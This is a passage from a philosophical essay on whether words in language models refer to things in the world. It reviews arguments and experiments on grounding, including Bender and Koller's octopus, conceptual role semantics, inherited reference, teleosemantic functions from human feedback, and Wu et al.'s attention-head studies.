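In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) looked for this arrangement by comparing language models' vectors for colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distance approximates how different two colours look. The two arrangements were significantly correlated, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. This shows that text carries information about how colours look, but a significant correlation can still be far too weak to match each colour word to its colour without a dictionary.

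In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few numerical colour codes with their names and asked them to name other codes. Many web pages list these codes, so a model might have memorised them. To account for this, they also rotated the colour space, which gave each name a different code but kept the relations among the colours. In another version, they assigned the codes at random. The largest model, GPT-3, did much better with the rotated colours than with the random ones. Although GPT-3 is now several generations old, the result separates the contributions of structure and outside labels. The relations helped the model extend a few examples to other colours, and the examples determined how the colour space was rotated.

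Text seems to preserve some features of human concepts better than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by language models. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. They included how pleasant a word's meaning is, how strongly people experience it through each sense, and how much it involves parts of the body such as the hands or feet. The models' ratings matched people's best on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and least well on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to the human ratings on visual features.

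These ratings test how well models describe a word on scales that people chose, not whether words can be matched by their relations. A model could inaccurately rate how people use their feet in football and still place "football" correctly among other sports. But the results cast doubt on whether text alone preserves all the relations that experience gives to a concept.

### What an inverted spectrum would leave unchanged

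Even if text preserved every relation among colours, comparing those relations might not reveal whether two people experience colours differently. John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person as a marigold looks to another, although both use colour words in the same way. If colour experience had a mirror symmetry, a person whose experiences were reversed along it would judge all similarities as everyone else does. An asymmetry would make such a reversal detectable, because someone who experienced light yellows as dark blues would judge some similarities differently.

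Even with asymmetry, however, there could still be another set of experiences with exactly the same relations, and the items in one system might not be colours at all. People readily match concepts from unrelated domains. Liu and Lupyan report in *Cross-domain semantic alignment* that people match doctors with pianos and nurses with violins. Their agreement shows that the relation between doctors and nurses has something in common with the relation between pianos and violins, but not that "doctor" refers to pianos. Similarly, a set of sounds with the same distances between them as a set of colours would match the colour words perfectly.

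Goldstone and Rogosky suggest that concepts could be matched in the same way with things that an instrument can measure, instead of with another person's concepts. For example, one could compare a model's vectors for colour words with measurements of the light reflected by paint samples. If the structure has no symmetries, one sample will fit "red" best. But the measurements are also a set of numbers, and someone had to choose to measure paint rather than sounds. The model learned from text written by people who could see colours, so its vectors do have a history that involves colours. Whether such a history gives words their reference is a separate question from how well the numbers match.

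A camera connects a network's activations to the world without relying on a good match between two sets of vectors. If someone repaints a red sample blue, the light reaching the camera changes, and so do the activations of a network that receives its images, but the language model's vector for "red" stays the same.

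## Whether words refer in language models trained on text

A language model trained only on text has no visual input, but most of the people who wrote the text could see. Researchers disagree about whether the writers' sight is enough for the model's own words to refer to anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language. Understanding probably requires more than reference, so the narrower question here is whether a model's word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

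### The octopus

The best-known argument that words don't refer in language models trained on text comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, which knows no English and has never been on land, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering the islanders itself. Its small talk is convincing, but when an islander asks how to build a coconut catapult or fight off a bear, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it has never encountered the things these words are about.

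The argument has three premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form (sounds, marks or bytes) and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. Training on text gives a system nothing but forms.
3. Nobody can work out the relation from the forms alone.

The catapult example has turned out to be a poor prediction about language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that models often give plausible answers to such questions, and therefore retells the story with an octopus whose deception the islanders may never detect. The octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing to it, but no conversation could reveal this.

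Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, describe a test in which someone puts several objects in front of the octopus and asks for the coconut. The octopus would still fail, because its skill with the word wouldn't help it pick out the object. However, this failure doesn't show that the octopus's word "coconut" lacks reference. Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms.

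### What assertions reveal

William Merrill and colleagues examined the third premise mathematically in 2021. Text contains *assertions*, such as a programmer's test that 2 + 3 equals 5, as well as evidence of which words occur together. In their formal model, a learner can look up whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. Its task is to *emulate* the language's meanings, which requires giving two expressions the same internal representation exactly when they have the same value.

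If every expression has the same value in all contexts, the learner can simply go through all possible expressions in a fixed order and represent each one by the first expression that equals it. If "5" comes first in the order, then "2 + 3" and "4 + 1" are both represented by "5". But the value of an expression often depends on context, as the value of x does in a program. For some languages of this kind, Merrill and colleagues proved that no algorithm can emulate the meanings perfectly, even with unlimited access to assertions, because the learner has to answer after finitely many questions and may not have asked about the context that would prove it wrong.

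This is a limit on perfect emulation, which people don't achieve either. A learner that succeeds in representing "the morning star" and "the evening star" in the same way has found out that they are the same thing, but not that the thing is a planet. The permutation argument applies to any set of sentences, so even an ideal source of assertions gives the learner only a structure in which Venus and Mars could trade places.

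Piantadosi and Hill think that text reveals more than intuition suggests. People's concepts shaped the text, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from it, just as physicists inferred gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and often leaves room for a zinc ion in exactly the right place, although its training never included one. This supports the claim that a network can infer hidden structure. But the physicists could see the moon, and if they had received the same numbers without knowing what had been measured, they could have found the equation without knowing that it described gravity.

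### Meaning without reference

In their main reply, Piantadosi and Hill reject the first premise. "Perpetual motion machine" means something even though there can't be one, and a treaty remains in force after someone burns the paper. The meanings of words for ordinary objects also seem to depend on more than their referents. People would recognise a microscopic postage stamp, or one made of scent for ants to detect, even if they had never considered such things. Each is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Explaining meaning by such roles is called conceptual role semantics, and Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role.

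The examples show that meaning involves more than reference and that some expressions can have meaning without a referent, but not that all expressions could. "Perpetual motion machine" is intelligible partly because "motion" and "machine" apply to things that exist. Piantadosi and Hill also claim that the right relations among concepts let one determine what a word refers to. That works for "stamp" if "letter" and "pay" already refer, which is the kind of case David Lewis accepted in his answer to Putnam, but it doesn't work for the whole vocabulary at once.

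If meaning is role, how much meaning a language model has is an empirical question. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) traces the idea that text contains the relevant information to the linguist Zellig Harris, who suggested in the 1950s that one could infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. Later networks learned a vector for each word by predicting its neighbours, and these vectors turned out to satisfy king − man + woman ≈ queen.

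Conversation alone can't show that a system has such roles. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that has a prepared answer for everything a person might say. It talks like an adult, but each answer is a separate entry in a table, so it has no concept of France to use across different questions. Millière and Buckner argue that language models are more than Blockheads because they combine patterns from their training data into new outputs. More direct evidence comes from the experiments in which replacing "France" with "China" changed a model's answers about capital, language and continent, because the model used the same internal state for all three.

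Other results, which van Duijn and colleagues review, suggest that the roles differ from ours:

- Models that learned in training that A is B often couldn't answer that B is A. They could name a celebrity's parent, for instance, but not the celebrity when given the parent. When both facts were in the prompt, they had no such difficulty.
- GPT-4 deciphered a simple code correctly in 51% of cases when the hidden sentence was a likely one, but in only 13% when it was unlikely. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, though likely sentences are still easier for them.
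- Some models defined an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to apply it.

On a conceptual role view, these findings are about meaning as well as performance. If a model defines an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but produces the wrong rhymes, its concept of ABAB overlaps with ours but isn't the same. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they think meaning comes in degrees.

### Reference through other people

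In 2024, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the cognitive scientist Tal Linzen defended the view that language models' words can refer. Most people who talk about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano never met him, and many know little about him. They refer to him because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. As Rhee (2026) summarises their view in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the words in a language model's input have the same history, so the input is more than a set of bare strings. Koch argued similarly in 2025 that models can inherit the reference of proper names and certain other terms from their training data.

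This answer avoids the permutation argument, because history singles out one interpretation. It also makes the network's computations much less important. A language model on Twin Earth could learn from identical text and end up with the same weights, yet its word "water" would refer to the different liquid in the rivers there.

A history of use also does not seem to be enough to make a word refer. A program that prints random words from a dictionary might print "Peano", and that string would have the same history as any other use of the name. Saul Kripke, whose work on names inspired this approach, thought that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same person as those they heard it from. The program probably doesn't intend anything, and whether a language model does is almost as controversial as whether its words refer.

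One can partly avoid the question of intention by asking what determines which thing a word refers to. The name "Paris" has one history of use that leads to the city in France and another that leads to a city in Texas. These histories don't explain why a model's sentence "Paris is on the Seine" is about the French city, so something in the model has to distinguish the two cities.

Rhee objects to picturing reference as a hook between one word and one thing. We can't inspect such hooks in other people, so we judge what they are talking about from how they draw distinctions, accept corrections and continue the conversation. He calls the structure behind this behavior a *referential profile*. In people, it includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings and habits of correction. People leave traces of these profiles in the text they write, and training turns the traces into relations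 among a model's weights and activations. Rhee therefore thinks a model may have a derivative kind of reference, though not the human kind.

Profiles explain how a model could keep the two cities apart, and one can test this by intervening on the state that supposedly represents the French city. But "water" has the same profile on Earth and Twin Earth, so determining what a word refers to requires a history as well as a profile. Rhee agrees that the source of grounding is human practice. The interpretability evidence he cites, such as features for particular entities, shows that models have stable states for Paris or the Golden Gate Bridge. Whether those states refer depends on the theory of reference one adopts.

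### Borrowing or going around

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) start from similar facts and conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it. They use category theory, the mathematics of how mappings combine, to compare two routes from a question to a set of propositions. They define a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On the human route, a person consults reliable sources and interprets them. On the model's route, the person writes a prompt, the model turns it into an output, and the person interprets the output.

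For a person in situation h, P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from the sources, and P_AI(h) is the set that a reader draws from the model's output. The output is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

A model's claim is a hallucination if the sources don't support it. Suppose the sources support only "Tom is a cat" and "Tom is an animal". If the model answers "Tom is a black cat", it has hallucinated, even if Tom is black. If the sources are wrong and Tom is a dog, the answer "Tom is a cat" is false but isn't a hallucination.

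Ambiguous prompts make soundness harder to guarantee. If two people ask where Paris is, one thinking of France and the other of Texas, their prompts are identical but call for different propositions. To be sound in both cases, a model can assert only propositions that are acceptable answers to both questions, for example that there is more than one Paris.

Floridi and colleagues' framework gives a precise account of hallucination, but it doesn't prove their claim about grounding. In their diagram, an arrow called "experience" leads from people directly to the world. The model has no such arrow, and its outputs become propositions only when a person interprets them. Someone who agrees with Mandelkern and Linzen would draw the diagram differently, because they think the output already refers before anyone reads it. Floridi and colleagues also stress that models lack unmediated access to the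 world, but people today can refer to Peano without having unmediated access to him.

The meaning in a model's training text does come from people. Under the zero semantical commitment condition, which Taddeo and Floridi proposed in 2005, nobody may upload meanings into the system, so a model that gets its meanings from people's text fails. Without that condition, one could say that the model inherits reference from those people.

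### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know whether a model's internal states could have meaning without an interpreter. Because these states are lists of numbers, they call this the *vector grounding problem*. They think people often confuse five kinds of grounding:

| Kind | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| referential | dogs |
| sensorimotor | sensory and motor representations in the same system, such as what a dog looks like |
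| relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| communicative | what the other person in a conversation understands by "dog" |
| epistemic | stored information, such as a database entry on dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four connect one representation to another without explaining how any representation is about dogs. Relational grounding, for instance, allows indefinitely many equally coherent networks of concepts, so something else must determine which one describes our world.

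Coelho Mollo and Millière test whether sensorimotor grounding, a version of which Harnad proposed, is the exception it appears to be. They imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings would connect the word "dog" with barking, fur and the movements of stroking. But like a language model, it would still receive only records of other people's contact with dogs. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, which they regard as a difference of degree.

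Chattopadhyay, Dandekar and Roy (2025), in *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, propose that a model's vector space can itself ground the meaning of symbols. On this proposal, words are the symbols, and "apple" gets its meaning from being near "banana" and far from "office desk". "Can fly" could be a direction shared by the vectors for most birds but not by the vector for "penguin". The system learns a task without changing any weights, by adding a second model's criticisms of its answers to the prompt.

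This grounding is relational under the table's classification, so it doesn't explain what makes the vector for "apple" about apples. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also count a symbol as grounded only if the properties in the vector space correspond to the meaning people intended, so people still supply the standard. Their experiments test whether the corrections improve the model's answers to 100 mathematics problems, but don't test what its words refer to.

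### Giving a state a job in the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can have referential grounding, using two conditions from philosophical theories of content. The first is that a state must carry information about something because of a causal connection with it. They think this connection can be indirect. Few people have handled enriched uranium, but our thoughts about it depend on a chain of testimony that leads back to it, and a language model is one more link in such a chain.

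The state must also have a function acquired through learning or selection, as teleosemantics requires, so that it can be wrong. Predicting the next token isn't enough for most words to refer, because a prediction is right if it matches the text, even if the text is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a *world-involving function*, one that a model can fulfil only if its output fits the facts.

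Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model acquires the function of making true statements through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them according to instructions that usually include truthfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and training then adjusts the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Since truth is part of the standard, on their view the model misrepresents the world when it says something false, even if the sentence was a likely continuation of the text.

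People rank answers by what they believe, though. If every rater wrongly thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reward "Sydney". We could say that the model's function is to tell the truth and it fails here, or that its function is to say what raters accept and it succeeds. The training history distinguishes these functions only when the raters are wrong, and then training rewards what they accept. A defender could reasonably answer that the raters' beliefs mostly depend on the facts and that their instructions ask for truth. But then the function depends on the people who wrote the instructions as well as on the process that changed the weights.

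Training a model to give truthful answers in general also doesn't establish that any particular word it uses refers. Perhaps no rater ever saw an answer about coconuts. To conclude that the model's "coconut" refers to coconuts, we would need evidence of a state that carries information about coconuts and that training strengthened or preserved because it carries that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't need to show this for every word, because they claim only that models can have grounded states and that some arguably do.

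They also think that a model might acquire such functions in limited domains without human feedback. Predicting text about a structured domain may favor states that track the domain itself. A prompt can also set a task with a factual standard, such as matching colour names with codes. The function would then last only as long as the model has the prompt, since the prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

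Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that grounded models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) discusses what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that when a model is grounded, its false statements are its own errors, not just sentences that readers take to be false.

### Connecting scenes with words

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a network that connect words with what is happening around the speakers. They trained small models from random weights on conversations with children, using transcripts that include notes such as "takes book from mother". Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. Before training, "book" in a note was no more similar to "book" in speech than "toy"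 was, so the network had to learn the connection.

To test for it, the researchers wrote a note that the child asked for a new book, followed by the child saying "I love this". They measured the *surprisal* of "book" as the next spoken word. Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives a word. Then they replaced "book" in the note with "toy" and measured the surprisal of the spoken "book" again. The *grounding information gain* is the second surprisal minus the first. For example, if the probability is 0.1 with the matching note and 0.01 with the other, the surprisals are 2.3 and 4.6, and the gain is 2.3. The researchers averaged the gain over 100 nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as mismatches.

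In transformers, the gain grew throughout training. It also grew in Mamba-2, a newer type of network that processes text as a sequence of changing states, but hardly grew in LSTMs, an older type that compresses everything it has read into a running summary. Early in training, the gain was larger for words whose two tokens often appeared in the same stretch of text, but this relationship weakened while the gain kept rising, so shared occurrences explain only part of the result.

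A 12-layer transformer connects the word in the note to the spoken word mainly through attention heads that Wu and colleagues call *aggregate heads*. Other heads, called gather heads, first collect information at the word in the note, and the aggregate heads then carry it to the position just before the spoken word. The researchers switched off heads of one kind and compared the resulting surprisal with the surprisal after switching off the same number of random heads. They did the same in a version where photographs replaced the notes.

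| Heads switched off | Surprisal | With random heads off | With no heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| gather heads, notes | 4.69 | 4.79 | 4.77 |
| aggregate heads, notes | 5.62 | 4.76 | 4.77 |
| aggregate heads, photographs | 8.96 | 8.11 | 7.69 |

Switching off the aggregate heads made the right word less likely in both cases, while switching off the gather heads made no difference. A matching scene had a smaller effect in the version with photographs, where a surprisal of 7.69 means that the right word typically had a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues also found heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a much larger model that takes images and text, but didn't test them systematically by switching them off.

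In the version with notes, "grounding" is a learned connection between two tokens that people chose to describe the scene or talk about it. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's classification, it is relational. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this part can naturally be viewed as a study of *symbol binding*, or how symbols connect with one another. If someone swapped books and toys in the world, and also swapped the words people used for them, the transcripts would be the same and so would the network.

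The photographs are a better test of reference. The network that turned them into vectors had learned from images alone, so it had not learned which words go with which objects. To create a mismatch, the researchers replaced the object in the photograph with generated content, which made the object's name a less likely prediction. The predicted word therefore depends on what the photograph shows, and training favored this dependence because it helped predict what people said about the picture. That comes close to satisfying both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, at least for simple nouns.

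### What images, tools and feedback add

A camera also lets a system refer to things nobody has written about. The history of the word "coconut" may be enough for a model to talk about coconuts in general, but it doesn't connect the word to a particular coconut on someone's kitchen table. If a person photographs that coconut and asks whether it is ripe, the model can use "it" to refer to the coconut through the photograph. A text-only model would depend on the person's description.

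Training on images doesn't improve a model's use of all words equally. In the study by Xu and colleagues, models trained on images came closer to people's ratings of visual features, but vision-language models have had trouble with basic relations such as "left of" and "under". Van Duijn and colleagues report that an extensive 2026 study found many of these problems persist. A model can therefore connect "cup" and "table" with the right parts of a picture and still confuse a cup on a table with one under it.

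Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. This seems right in principle, since a camera attached to an untrained network causally connects the network's states to objects without giving those states the function of representing them. In practice, though, training on images and words together is a fairly direct way to provide both the causal connection and the function.

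Tools give a model another connection to the world. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that deletes a file and then can't open it, or runs a program and detects that it failed. Such tools connect words like "file" and "delete" to the world as directly as a camera connects "red". If someone moves a file, the next file list the model receives will change, and so will the model's activations. A tool that only searches the web does less for "coconut", because it returns more text written by people.

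Van Duijn and colleagues point out that this feedback mostly arrives as text in the model's prompt and changes the weights only if developers use records of such episodes for further training. Such training could considerably affect the argument about functions. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what raters think of it, so training that rewards working programs avoids the raters' mistakes, at least where the tests are good. But van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment on whether acting with tools changes a model's representations of words. The evidence on tools therefore shows only that a connection exists when the model is in use.

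### Which disputes are about facts?

Van Duijn and colleagues call the philosophical dispute partly a dispute about words, and a comparison of what each position demands supports this:

| Position | What a word or state needs | Does training on text provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | a relation to what speakers intend to communicate | no |
| Piantadosi and Hill | a role among other concepts | partly |
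| Mandelkern and Linzen | a community's history of use | yes |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | a causal connection and a world-involving function | in limited domains, and more widely after human feedback |
| Floridi and colleagues | unmediated access to the world | no |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | a suitable place in the vector space | yes |

Bender and Koller agree with Piantadosi and Hill that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut. They disagree about whether its skill with the word counts as meaning, and no experiment on the octopus would settle that. Floridi and colleagues and Mandelkern and Linzen also agree that people originally connected the words to the world. They differ on whether a model that depends on this connection inherits reference or avoids the problem of connecting words to the world itself, which is largely a choice of description.

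If a model's words refer only when somebody interprets them, a false report that nobody reads isn't about anything. If they refer because of their history or function, the report is false as soon as the model writes it, and a program that uses it acts on a false claim about the world.

Researchers can test other disagreements directly. They can measure how closely a model's use of "parent" or "ABAB" matches human use, and whether training with images or tools changes the model's internal states for "under" or "file". To study what human feedback selects for, they could recruit raters who share a known false belief, such as the one about Sydney. After training, they could look for a state that still distinguishes the true answer from the one the raters preferred, then change that state to see whether the model uses it.
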